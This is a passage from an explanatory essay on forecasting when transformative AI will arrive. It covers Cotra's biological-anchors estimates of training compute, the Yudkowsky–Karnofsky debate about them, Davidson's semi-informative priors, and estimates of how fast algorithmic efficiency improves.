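Cotra also tried a model that assigns less data to longer timescales. It uses ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times as long as the one before. A fraction *q* of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next, and so on, with the remainder going to the longest. The average horizon is about 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2. Nobody has measured *q*, and the compute requirement differs by more than five OOM between these two values.

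She at first leaned towards thinking that long episodes would dominate, but finished her investigation very uncertain. Differing intuitions on this question seemed to be an important source of disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to. So she split the range from one second to 32 years into three bands of three orders of magnitude each, and treated each band as a separate hypothesis with a log-uniform distribution. She called the boundaries somewhat arbitrary.

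Cotra's horizon, *H*, describes the feedback during training, whereas the time horizon that the evaluation group METR measures is the length of task a model can complete. If skills learned from short signals carry over to long tasks, a model with an effective horizon of a few seconds could finish an hour-long task. METR's results therefore don't rule out an anchor of seconds, although Astral Codex Ten argues that they do because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. The blog has a better argument against an anchor of years, which is that most human projects take less time than that or can be divided into parts that do.

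### The lifetime and evolution sums

For the lifetime and evolution hypotheses, Cotra skipped the formula and went straight from a biological total to training compute.

The lifetime estimate multiplies the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s by the time a person needs to go from infancy to peak productivity, about a billion seconds (32 years). The result is 1e24 FLOP, which was only one order of magnitude more than AlphaStar's training run had used.

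Cotra thought 1e24 was far too low and raised the median by three OOM. Existing models already needed much more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, about 100 lifetimes for GPT-3 and 10,000 for AlphaStar. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects, which a network would have to learn. In a comparison of human technology with natural counterparts, manufacturing costs tended to be 3 to 5 OOM worse than nature's. These are all reasons to raise the median, but they don't determine by how much, and Cotra says she settled on three OOM "somewhat arbitrarily". She gave the adjustment a standard deviation of about five OOM, with a longer tail towards higher values.

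The hypothesis also fits badly with Cotra's formula. She thought it was most plausible if a much smaller model were enough and training gave very fast feedback. A model with 1e12 parameters that runs at 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, with a ten-second horizon, would need about 7e25 FLOP to train, well below the lifetime median. But it would use a thousandth as many FLOP per subjective second as the brain, and Cotra saw no strong reason to expect engineers to beat natural selection by that much.

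For evolution, she multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation that all animals perform at any one moment. Animals split from other complex life about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 1e16 seconds. For the second factor she used nematodes, tiny worms whose population she put at about 1e21. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed that each worm performs 10,000 FLOP/s:

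1e21 worms × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP.

Leaving out large animals makes less difference than one might expect. Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s perform 7e24 FLOP every second, slightly less than the worms' 1e25, and for most of evolutionary history there were far fewer people or none. (Astral Codex Ten gives the evolution anchor as 1e45, which is four OOM above Cotra's figure.)

She left this median unchanged, although she saw good reasons to lower it. Natural populations are as large as their habitat allows, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and whether an animal survives is a noisy test of its intelligence. But she might also have undercounted the compute needed, for instance by leaving out whatever came before true neurons or the simulation of early animals' DNA. She called leaving the median alone an "easy fudge" to make up for such omissions.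 It also kept the evolution hypothesis above the long-horizon one, where she thought it belonged. The distribution again has a standard deviation of about five OOM around the sum, but its longer tail is towards lower values.

### The genome hypothesis and a missing model

Evolution searched over genomes rather than finished brains, and the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. Cotra's genome hypothesis keeps the speed of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second but replaces the 3e14 parameters with 7.5e8, and sets the horizon between 1 and 32 years.

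Taken literally, this describes a network in which each parameter takes part in about 13 million operations a second, compared with about 30 in the ordinary brain-sized network. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a network within a few years, because if such designs were easy to find, researchers would already be using them to save compute. She found it more plausible to treat the genome as a clue to how much of an ordinary network's training has to be long-horizon, with the rest learned from short signals.

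She tested the idea on a much easier problem, training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She set the horizon at one hour and guessed that the model would need 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, a tenth of her figure for a mouse brain. An ordinary network that uses that much compute has about 3e9 parameters. The formula then gives 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices, which is expensive enough to make it unsurprising that nobody had built such a model.

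A mouse genome, however, is about the same size as a human one. If the genome determines the cost, 7.5e8 parameters would be enough, and with one hour-long data point for each parameter, Cotra estimated the cost at about $2.25 million. (Her inputs multiply to $2.7 million.) Many organisations could afford that, and researchers had tried meta-learning in various ways, but no such model existed in July 2020. She counted this as substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

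The comparison is somewhat unfair because the $200 million figure relies on the scaling formula, which calls for about 22 data points per parameter at that size, while the $2.25 million figure assumes one. Applying the same formula to 7.5e8 parameters gives about 29 data points per parameter and raises the cost to about $77 million. Cotra's published median for the genome hypothesis suggests a number closer to two, which would make the test cost about $6 million, so her inputs are slightly inconsistent.

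How strongly the missing model counts against the genome hypothesis depends on which price is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives the hypothesis a 20% chance and thinks that, if it were true, there is a 50% chance somebody would have built the model at the lower price. If the hypothesis is false, nobody could have built it. Since nobody did, the 20% falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. At $77 million, the chance that somebody would have tried might be only 10%, and the 20% would fall only to about 18%. The update also depends on the guess that a tenth of a mouse brain is enough, since a larger model would have cost more.

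### What was measured and what was judged

Most of the biology in Cotra's prior is reasonably well known compared with the steps that turn it into a training requirement.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the human genome | 7.5e8 bytes | Measurement |
| Firings in the brain | 1e13 to 2e15 per second | Rough measurement |
| FLOP per parameter for each input | 1 to 100 | Measurement on existing networks |
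| Number of nematodes | 1e20 to 1e22 | Rough estimate from ecology |
| *K* and *α* | 1,700 and 0.8 | Theory and experiments on smaller networks, extrapolated |
| Speed of the model relative to the brain | 10 times | Judgement |
| Effective horizon length | 1 second to 32 years | Judgement |
| Training compute relative to a lifetime | 1,000 times, give or take 5 OOM | Judgement |
| Training compute relative to evolution | Equal, give or take 5 OOM | Judgement |
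| Weights on the hypotheses | 5% to 30% | Judgement |

The measured quantities are uncertain by about two orders of magnitude. The horizon length alone spans nine orders of magnitude, so better neuroscience would narrow this prior very little.

All the hypotheses except evolution also rely on the same estimate of the brain's compute, 1e15 FLOP/s. If the true figure is ten times higher, the lifetime and genome medians each rise by one OOM and the three horizon medians by 1.8 OOMs. Similar results from several of these hypotheses therefore only weakly confirm one another.

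### How Cotra chose the weights

Cotra began with the hypotheses that required the most compute and worked down. She gave a 90% probability that the amount in the evolution hypothesis, or less, would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Her main reason was that machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with far less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than the animals in the evolution hypothesis perform in one second. She could see a case for about 75%, but not for 50% or less.

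Next, she put 80% on the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute. She regarded long horizons as a cautious default because they require no shortcuts around the feedback problem and no unusual network design. If this much compute was too little, either gradient descent couldn't find a transformative model or her quantities were far too small, and she saw no strong positive reason to believe either.

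She then assigned 5% to the lifetime hypothesis, 20% to short horizons, 10% to the genome, 30% to medium horizons, which she considered the most likely, and the remaining 15% to long horizons. Epoch AI's summary has 15% on short horizons and 20% on long ones. Moving those five points from short to long horizons raises the centre by only about 0.4 OOM.

If each hypothesis is treated as a single point at its median, the median of the mixture is 3e34 FLOP, which is the medium-horizon hypothesis. Astral Codex Ten notes that dropping all the other anchors would barely change the model's estimates. This is true of the centre of the distribution, but the other anchors account for much of its width. The differences between the six medians produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 orders of magnitude, not counting the spread within each hypothesis. How far a new study should move the forecaster depends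 on this width.

Some other choices of weight matter far more. Cotra could see how someone might put only a third of the weight, instead of 80%, on the long-horizon hypothesis and hypotheses that require less compute. If that person kept 10% on "none of these" and put the rest on evolution, the median would rise from 3e34 to 1e41. No observation in her report rules out this weighting. She says that how to divide the weight between hypotheses depends on intuitions that differ from person to person.

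### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use power too differently for the comparison to help. He thinks the same is true of computation. Evolution blindly tried variations, whereas researchers have insights and invent new designs, so the amount of computation evolution used is no guide to how much researchers will need.

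Yudkowsky saw Cotra's report as the latest in a line of similar mistakes, including the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 use of the computing power of one brain to predict human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. He also invoked Platt's Law, the half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median of 2050 fitted the rule, which suggested to him that a model with so many adjustable inputs had just produced the date people find comfortable.

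Karnofsky defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* as setting a soft upper bound. He argued that once developers can afford a brute-force route to transformative AI, they can take it or any cheaper route they have found by then, so the bound holds even if they don't use gradient descent on a brain-sized network. On the brain's 20 watts, he said he would be interested in forecasts based on power if AI performance rose steadily with power use, if machines had reached insect-like abilities at about the power insects use, and if there were no better measure. He thinks computation comes close to meeting these conditions.

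One commenter restated Yudkowsky's point as a claim that evolution took one path through the space of possible minds and researchers are taking another, so anyone who uses the first to predict the second has to show that they are similar enough. Karnofsky replied that a large difference between the paths doesn't refute the guess that research will need no more computation than evolution did. Another commenter thought the paths were linked, because deep learning is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer the brain.

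The main disagreement is over whether the brute-force route would work at all. If it would not, the compute it requires is not an upper bound. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT model scaled up to Cotra's specifications would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that, given decades of further innovation, something not too far from the GPT design was a strong contender, though he did not claim that the exact design would succeed. Events so far have favoured Karnofsky, since deep learning has kept improving with scale and, according to Astral Codex Ten, no new paradigm has replaced it.

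Karnofsky responded to Platt's Law by saying that his own median was 40 years away and that several people who had drawn on the same report had medians of 15 years or less. This spread shows that the report doesn't force everyone to the same comfortable number, but it also suggests that the anchors constrain users' forecasts rather weakly. Karnofsky also thought that Moravec's forecast looked impressive for its time, and that "a few decades" had been a good answer for a few decades.

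In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky says he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard and still finds the anchors useful. They are relevant as bounds, but an upper bound on the compute needed is not a central estimate, which is how Cotra's numbers usually appear. If 3e34 FLOP would be enough for one particular method, the most efficient method might need much less.

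Cotra recognised this, but she treated the output as a rough central estimate because other distortions pushed the other way. She admitted that she was mentally combining many considerations that a more principled analysis would handle separately. A forecaster who uses her distribution as a prior therefore also adopts her judgement that the distortions roughly offset each other, and risks adjusting a second time for the possibility that transformative AI could be built with less compute.

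### The cost of simulating environments

Cotra's evolution estimate counts only the computation inside nervous systems. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the environment the animals evolved in. The commenter who described the two paths thought the total compute would be so large, and would depend so heavily on how detailed the simulation needed to be, that it would be of little use for estimating timelines.

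Elsewhere in her report, Cotra expects an environment to take much less compute to run than the agent inside it. That is plausible for an agent that performs 1e16 FLOP/s. But the typical animal in the evolution estimate is a worm that performs 10,000 FLOP/s, and it's hard to see how simulating its body and the soil around it could take less than that. If the environment took 1e9 FLOP/s per worm, for example, the total would be 1e46 FLOP instead of 1e41.

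Researchers could save a lot of compute elsewhere by using smaller populations and cleaner tests of the abilities they want. A simple simulated environment may also be good enough. OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in one, and the agents developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them. It isn't clear whether the corrected estimate would be higher or lower.

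Raising the evolution median by five OOM doesn't move the mixture's median, because the evolution hypothesis has only 10% of the weight. The change matters more for the bounding argument. According to Karnofsky, even the evolution anchor taken alone implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century, and a higher median would lower that figure. A draft post, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, reviews criticisms of the anchor and derives an alternative estimate from thermodynamics. This is a useful check because it needn't share the errors of an estimate that sums neural computation over worms.

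A related problem with the horizon hypotheses is that they give the amount of experience a model needs, but somebody still has to supply it, and adding FLOP to the formula doesn't represent a shortage of data or environments. Another commenter on Karnofsky's reply thought it was lucky for GPT-3 that people had already written an enormous amount of text, and that nobody knew what data would teach a model the skills that matter most. A third replied that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion hiring 2,000 professionals for five years to build environments and collect data. The first commenter answered that this works for tasks such as translation, where it is obvious what to collect, but may not work for harder ones. Cotra accepted that her probabilities should come down somewhat to allow for missing data and environments.

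### How efficient networks are relative to the brain

In 2026, David Schneider-Joseph raised a problem with the step from the brain's speed to the model's, in a comment relayed by Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged artificial systems to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip with that of the brain. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and that someone who made them twenty years earlier or later would have reached much the same answer. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, hadn't heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

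The figure of 2.5 OOM doesn't match the one-OOM shift that Cotra used to get from 1e15 to 1e16. The difference matters because *F* affects the training requirement twice, so an extra 1.5 OOM in the model's speed would raise the horizon medians by about 2.7 OOM.

Schneider-Joseph's point holds whichever figure is right. Forecasters who use Cotra's distribution count algorithmic progress from 2020, but if a central input would have been the same in 2000 or 2040, that starting date is partly arbitrary. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms improve by one order of magnitude every five years. Starting the count twenty years too late would then overstate the progress still needed by four orders of magnitude, and starting it twenty years too early would understate it by the same amount.

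The rest of the formula is based more closely on the machine learning of 2020. Cotra took the ratio of FLOP to parameters from the networks of the time, and estimated *K* and *α* partly from experiments on them. The lifetime hypothesis is only partly based on such systems, because her shift of three OOM drew on comparisons between human technology and nature as well as on the training data of GPT-3 and AlphaStar. For the evolution hypothesis, she reused her distribution for how artificial designs compare with brains, so that hypothesis has the same weakness as the horizon hypotheses.

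## Priors built from ignorance and from other technologies

A forecaster who distrusts comparisons with brains and evolution can start from the fact that people have been trying to build human-level AI since the 1950s and have not yet succeeded. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule for records of this kind, known as Laplace's rule of succession. He imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last *N* days, and who assumes that it has the same unknown chance of rising every day. If that person starts by treating every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the probability of another sunrise is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

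Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, began by applying Laplace's rule of succession to AGI. He counted from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that launched the field of AI, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. The rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year. The chance of no AGI in the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%, leaving about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

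Davidson used "AGI" to mean computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. This target differs from Cotra's TAI, but Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer of his report, labels some of his results as TAI.

Davidson rejected the 20% because Laplace's rule starts with too high a probability. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The 20% is then too high as well, because under the rule the failures so far are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. Davidson compares this to guessing that a building which has stood for a month will stand for only one more month, when anyone could have known before construction began that most buildings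 last far longer.

The early forecasts also depend on the length of each trial. With two-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%. By 2020 the choice hardly matters, and the 16-year forecast is about 20% either way. But a rule that gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however short the trial, can't sensibly describe what anyone believed in 1956.

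### Davidson's four inputs

Laplace's rule works as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. Davidson kept these imaginary observations but let the forecaster choose them, and called the result a semi-informative prior. It has four inputs:

- the start time, before which failures tell us very little
- the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year
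- the first-trial probability, *f*, which is the chance of success on the first trial
- the number of virtual successes, *v*, which controls how fast failures lower that chance.

There are *v* imaginary successes among *v*/*f* imaginary observations. After *n* real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is therefore *v*/(*v*/*f* + *n*). With one virtual success, this simplifies to

1/(1/*f* + *n*).

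Davidson's central value for *f* is 1/300 a year. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4.2%. (Epoch AI gives 4% as the first-trial probability, but it is the result of the calculation.)

The same cancellation works for any number of years. After *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials is *k*/(1/*f* + *n* + *k* − 1). For the 16 years to 2036, that is 16/(1/*f* + 79). The forecast is almost proportional to *f* when *f* is much smaller than 1/79, and levels off near 20% when *f* is much larger.

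The start time and the number of virtual successes matter much less. With *f* at 1/300, moving the start to 2000 raises the forecast only to 4.8%, and moving it to 1945 lowers it to 4.1%. One could even start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. Davidson would then give ancient years much less weight than modern ones, because technology advanced so slowly in ancient times. Under his three ways of weighting them, the years before 1956 are equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the forecast is still about 3%.

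He chose the number of virtual successes by asking which updates looked reasonable. If someone initially gives AGI a 1/100 chance each year, then with 0.1 virtual successes, 50 years of failure would reduce this to 1/600, which seems excessive for a fairly unsurprising result. With 10 virtual successes, even 100 years of failure would reduce it only to 1/110. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly used 1.

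### Choosing the first-trial probability

That leaves *f*, which Davidson estimated from four reference classes. He considered all four arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | Evidence or assumption | Implied *f* per year | Relevance, in his view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | Eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Highest |
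| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in a decade | Below 1/100 | Weak |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 | Moderate |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a year | About 1/170 | Lowest |

The best data in the table come from the class that least resembles AGI. The class he found most relevant has worse data, because he listed only successes and left out projects that failed or are still unfinished. He tried to correct for this with a cautious estimate of 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success within 100 years and a 50% chance within 299.

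Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives forecasts for 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%. Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply. He didn't work out what these would imply, but someone who took them seriously could easily end up below his range. The framework still leaves forecasters free to choose a reference class, but it confines most of that freedom to one number, which makes it easier to see what two forecasters disagree about.

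### Compute as a series of trials

A calendar year is an odd unit of progress when the resources going into AI are growing so fast, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He expected a typical research field to grow by 4.3% a year, the average for American research and development from 1930 to 2014, whereas AI was growing by about 11%. AI therefore had about two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field, and his central forecast for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%.

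For compute, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone had used to develop an AI system. Multiplying compute by ten takes about 231 such increases, so every order of magnitude contains the same number of trials, and the framework becomes a prior over the logarithm of compute. If each additional FLOP were a trial instead, almost all the probability would fall within one or two orders of magnitude, and he didn't think anyone knew the answer that precisely.

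With one virtual success, the prior has a simple form. Let *M* be the number of OOM above the starting point at which AGI reaches even odds. The chance that it takes no more than *z* OOM is then

*z*/(*z* + *M*).

Davidson's trials represent each year's largest training run, using the algorithms available by then, so his distribution isn't quite a prior over Cotra's compute requirement. A forecaster who treats Davidson's distribution as a prior over the compute required with 2020 algorithms, and then adds algorithmic progress, will count some of that progress twice.

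To find *M*, Davidson first asked how many doublings of compute are worth one doubling of research effort. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is equivalent to about five and a half doublings of compute, while total research effort doubled roughly once. He used 5 as his central value and also tried 1 and 10.

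An even chance of AGI after 299 years of typical research growth means an even chance after about 18 doublings of research effort. If each of those equals five doublings of compute, the total is 91 doublings, or 27.3 OOM. Davidson started the count at the compute that one dollar could buy in 1956, and GPT-3 used 17.7 OOM more than that. He expected the price of compute to fall by another two OOM by 2036. If the largest run then cost $100 million, it would use 3.3 OOM more compute than GPT-3, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 3.3/(27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3), or 7%.

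With these inputs, the median compute requirement is about 1e33 FLOP. Its rough agreement with Cotra's distribution, which is centred on 3e34, is mostly a coincidence, because the median depends heavily on how much compute a doubling of research is worth. If it is worth only one doubling of compute, the median falls to 2e11 FLOP, a level developers passed long ago, and if it is worth ten, the median rises to about 1e60. The forecasts for 2036 vary much less, at 13% and 4.4% respectively, so this prior is more useful for estimating near-term probabilities than the compute requirement.

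Davidson then tried two biological quantities, although he said that using them departed somewhat from the spirit of his report. One version assumed even odds of success by the lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP. The other assumed even odds by Cotra's evolution figure of 1e41 FLOP and started the count at 1e21, the compute a brain performs in two weeks. He reasoned that developers would need at least that much to run a brain-sized system long enough to find its faults. His fourth approach was a log-uniform prior from 1e21 to 1e41 FLOP, with 20% of the probability reserved for higher values.

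| Basis for the compute prior | AGI by 2036 if the largest run costs $100 million | If it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Compute relative to research, at 5 to 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Even odds by 1e24 FLOP | 9% | 16% |
| Even odds by 1e41 FLOP, counting from 1e21 | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform from 1e21 to 1e41 FLOP | 15% | 28% |

The cheaper scenario was meant to be conservative. It implies that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 6e26 FLOP. OpenAI passed that level in 2026 if the outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right.

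Davidson gave the four approaches equal weight, which led to a central estimate of 15%. His summary compares the three kinds of trial:

| Trial | Low inputs | Central inputs | High inputs | High inputs and a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

A late start raises the results because it leaves fewer failures to count. For compute, half the weight in the central and high columns is already on a late start, so part of the gap between the compute and calendar-year results comes from this choice rather than from the growth of compute.

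### The overall estimate

To reach a single figure, Davidson put 30% of his initial weight on each kind of trial and the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then used Bayes' rule to update the weights, which shifted weight from versions that had assigned a high probability to AGI by 2020 to the others. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Cautious choices throughout gave 1% for 2036, and aggressive choices gave 18%.

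When the weights are updated, raising the first-trial probability can lower the forecast. Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and puts the other 80% on a prior that treats each calendar year as a trial. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.9%. Raising the first-trial probability to 1/10 lowers it to 5.9%, because 64 years of failure would then be so unlikely if AGI were possible that the chance of it being impossible rises to 67%. Davidson took this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

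The overall 8% is about half of what compute trials give on their own. Someone who thinks compute is the main driver of progress would therefore start nearer 15%, while someone who thinks AI is an ordinary research field would start nearer 4%. The 8% is an average whose weights Davidson chose by intuition. He meant all these figures as a starting point, since they leave out everything researchers have learned about how AI systems work and what they can do.

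### Log-uniform priors and their end points

Davidson used a log-uniform prior for one of his compute estimates because his own framework, semi-informative priors, handles upper limits badly. Its distributions have very long tails, so the only way to make a high value unlikely is to put more probability near the start. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI needs more than 1e20 FLOP and 90% sure that it needs no more than 1e40. With one virtual success, the framework gives a median requirement of 1e23 FLOP. If the forecaster becomes 95% sure of the upper limit, the median falls to about 1e21, although the forecaster has learned nothing about small training runs.

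A log-uniform prior avoids this. Davidson's version spreads 80% probability evenly over 20 orders of magnitude (OOM) of compute, or 4% per OOM. Existing runs had covered 2.7 OOM by 2020, and redistributing the probability assigned to those raises the rest to about 4.5% per OOM. With $100 billion of spending, compute would grow by another 6.3 OOM by 2036, which gives a 28% probability (6.3 × 4.5%) of reaching the required compute by then.

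The prior does not express pure ignorance, because someone has to choose where its range begins and ends. Lowering the bottom of the range from 1e21 to 1e15 reduces the 28% only to 26%, because existing runs have already passed the added values. The top matters far more. With the same 20% set aside above it, an upper end of 1e35 gives 43%, and an upper end of 1e51 gives 18%. Davidson took his upper end from Cotra's evolution estimate, which relies on figures for nematodes, so the prior's most important number depends on biological assumptions that the prior seems to avoid.

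A log-uniform distribution over 20 OOM has a standard deviation of about 5.8 OOM, so a study with an error of 4 OOM would get roughly two thirds of the weight. New evidence would move Davidson's compute prior even more. Its tail is so long that it has no finite standard deviation, and with his central inputs it is only about a quarter denser at 1e28 FLOP than at 1e34, so almost any informative study in that range would determine the answer.

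### What could researchers do with 12 more orders of magnitude?

In 2021, Kokotajlo proposed one way to choose an upper end point without estimating the computation done by animal nervous systems over evolution. He asked what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times as much compute (12 OOM), or about 3e35 FLOP instead of GPT-3's 3e23. His suggestions included a vastly larger system similar to AlphaStar, an artificial rerun of evolution, and a simulation of a scanned human brain.

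The question makes a vague disagreement more concrete, because people who say that more compute will never be enough have to explain why all these projects would fail, and their opponents have to name one that would work. The answer also fits directly into Cotra's model, as the share of the distribution over the 2020 requirement that lies below 3e35. That share is 65% if we treat each of her hypotheses as a single point at its median.

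Suppose a forecaster considers the projects and decides there is an 80% chance that 12 OOM would be enough. Spreading that 80% evenly over the 12 OOM gives 6.7% to each and 40% to the first six. Larger budgets and cheaper chips could supply a few OOM, and better algorithms reduce the requirement further, so the forecaster would have to take fairly early dates seriously.

The obvious objection is that a project that needs all 12 OOM is no evidence about what people could do with six. A brain simulation that takes 1e35 FLOP can't be run with a millionth of that compute, and half the compute needed to rerun evolution wouldn't produce half the result. Someone could accept all of Kokotajlo's scenarios and still believe that nothing below 1e34 FLOP would work.

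This is right about the scenarios, which support an upper bound. The 40% for the first six OOM comes from the decision to spread the probability evenly. Other distributions fit the same 80% equally well. The first six OOM get 20% if the probability per OOM rises steadily from zero, and nothing if all of the 80% lies in the last three.

Still, a forecaster needs a reason to put all the probability near the top of the range. The scenarios are projects that somebody happened to think of, with little effort to reduce the compute they require, and it would be surprising if the most efficient successful method needed nearly as much. Some of them also have useful smaller versions. Researchers can train a game-playing agent at any size, so if a huge one would be transformative, a forecaster needs some reason to think one a thousand times smaller would not be. An even spread is a reasonable default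 for someone with no view about this, but the argument for it has to rest on more efficient methods and smaller versions, not on how impressive the largest projects would be.

### Does it matter that research isn't a series of trials?

Davidson's framework treats research as repeated attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success, but real research builds on earlier work. The basic model makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI, although researchers then had no chance of building it because they lacked the advances that came later. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and called the prior useless.

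Davidson replied that the trials are not needed. Any choice of inputs implies a distribution over the total time, research or compute that AGI will take, and one can adopt that distribution directly. With one virtual success, the probability that AGI arrives on trial *n* is approximately *β*/(*β* + *n*)², where *β* is 1/*f* − 1. This answers part of the commenter's complaint, because *β* is the median number of trials until AGI arrives. Someone who finds the first trial meaningless can instead ask whether a 50% chance of AGI within 299 years seems about right.

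Davidson also tested a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes success in the early years very unlikely. With the chance of success in the first 100 years held at 25%, the forecast for 2036 was 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. A version in which the achievements had to come in order behaved similarly after about 50 years. He concluded that any reasonable alternative would change his results by less than a factor of two.

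These models agree partly because none of them contains any information about how many steps remained in 2020. Adding that information can change the answer greatly. If we know that three independent steps are still missing after 64 years of effort, applying Laplace's rule to each gives a 0.8% chance of completing all three by 2036, compared with 20% for one step. Davidson left such evidence out deliberately, and the assumption of independence is extreme, since progress on one step would usually help with the others. But the models' agreement shows only that the shape of the distribution matters little when evidence about the state of the field is excluded.

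The reply can also be tested on compute, where the choice of distribution is less constrained. Three priors that all give even odds of AGI by 1e41 FLOP give different probabilities of AGI by 2036, assuming the largest run then costs $100 billion and uses about 6e29 FLOP. Davidson's distribution, counted from 1e21 FLOP, gives 22%. A log-uniform prior with half its probability between 1e21 and 1e41 FLOP gives 17%, well within his factor of two. A normal distribution centred on 1e41 FLOP with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude gives about 1%.

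Davidson would rule out the normal distribution because it concentrates probability on a narrow range of compute, which he didn't think someone in deep ignorance could justify. His reply therefore answers the complaint about independent trials, as long as the alternatives are also spread widely. He concedes, though, that without the trials there is no particular reason to use his family of distributions. A forecaster with some reason to expect a peak, as Cotra had for each of her hypotheses, could start from the same median and reasonably reach an answer more than ten times lower.

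## Estimating algorithmic progress from a few studies

Whichever prior forecasters start from, they also need to know how fast better algorithms reduce the compute that training takes. They use this rate to project how much the physical compute needed to meet a given requirement falls each year, and to convert recent training runs into the 2020 units that Cotra used. Epoch AI makes the same kind of conversion in its interactive model.

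Some studies give the rate of algorithmic progress as a yearly multiple and others as a halving time. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every *h* months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/*h*) a year. A halving time of 24 months is 1.4x a year, and one of 8 months is 2.8x.

Without algorithmic progress, the seven OOM between Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians would take 10 or 26 years to cover, depending on how fast physical compute grows. Algorithmic progress of 1.3x a year would cut these figures to about 9 and 18 years, and 3x a year would cut them to about 6 and 9. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore matters most if growth in physical compute slows down.

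Converting to 2020 units partly offsets this effect. Over six years, progress of 3x a year multiplies to a factor of about 700, whereas halving every two years gives only 8. If the faster rate is right, developers have already tried amounts of compute covering much more of Cotra's distribution without producing TAI, so the requirement is probably higher than she thought, even though they are approaching it faster.

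### Six image classifiers

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which Davidson also used to compare research effort with compute. Hernandez and Brown took open-source versions of image classifiers published since 2012 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. A classifier matched AlexNet if the right label was among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images. They calculated the compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it.

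EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the computation per pass, so it needed 44 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown fitted a trend through the six networks that were each the most efficient of their time, and found that the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

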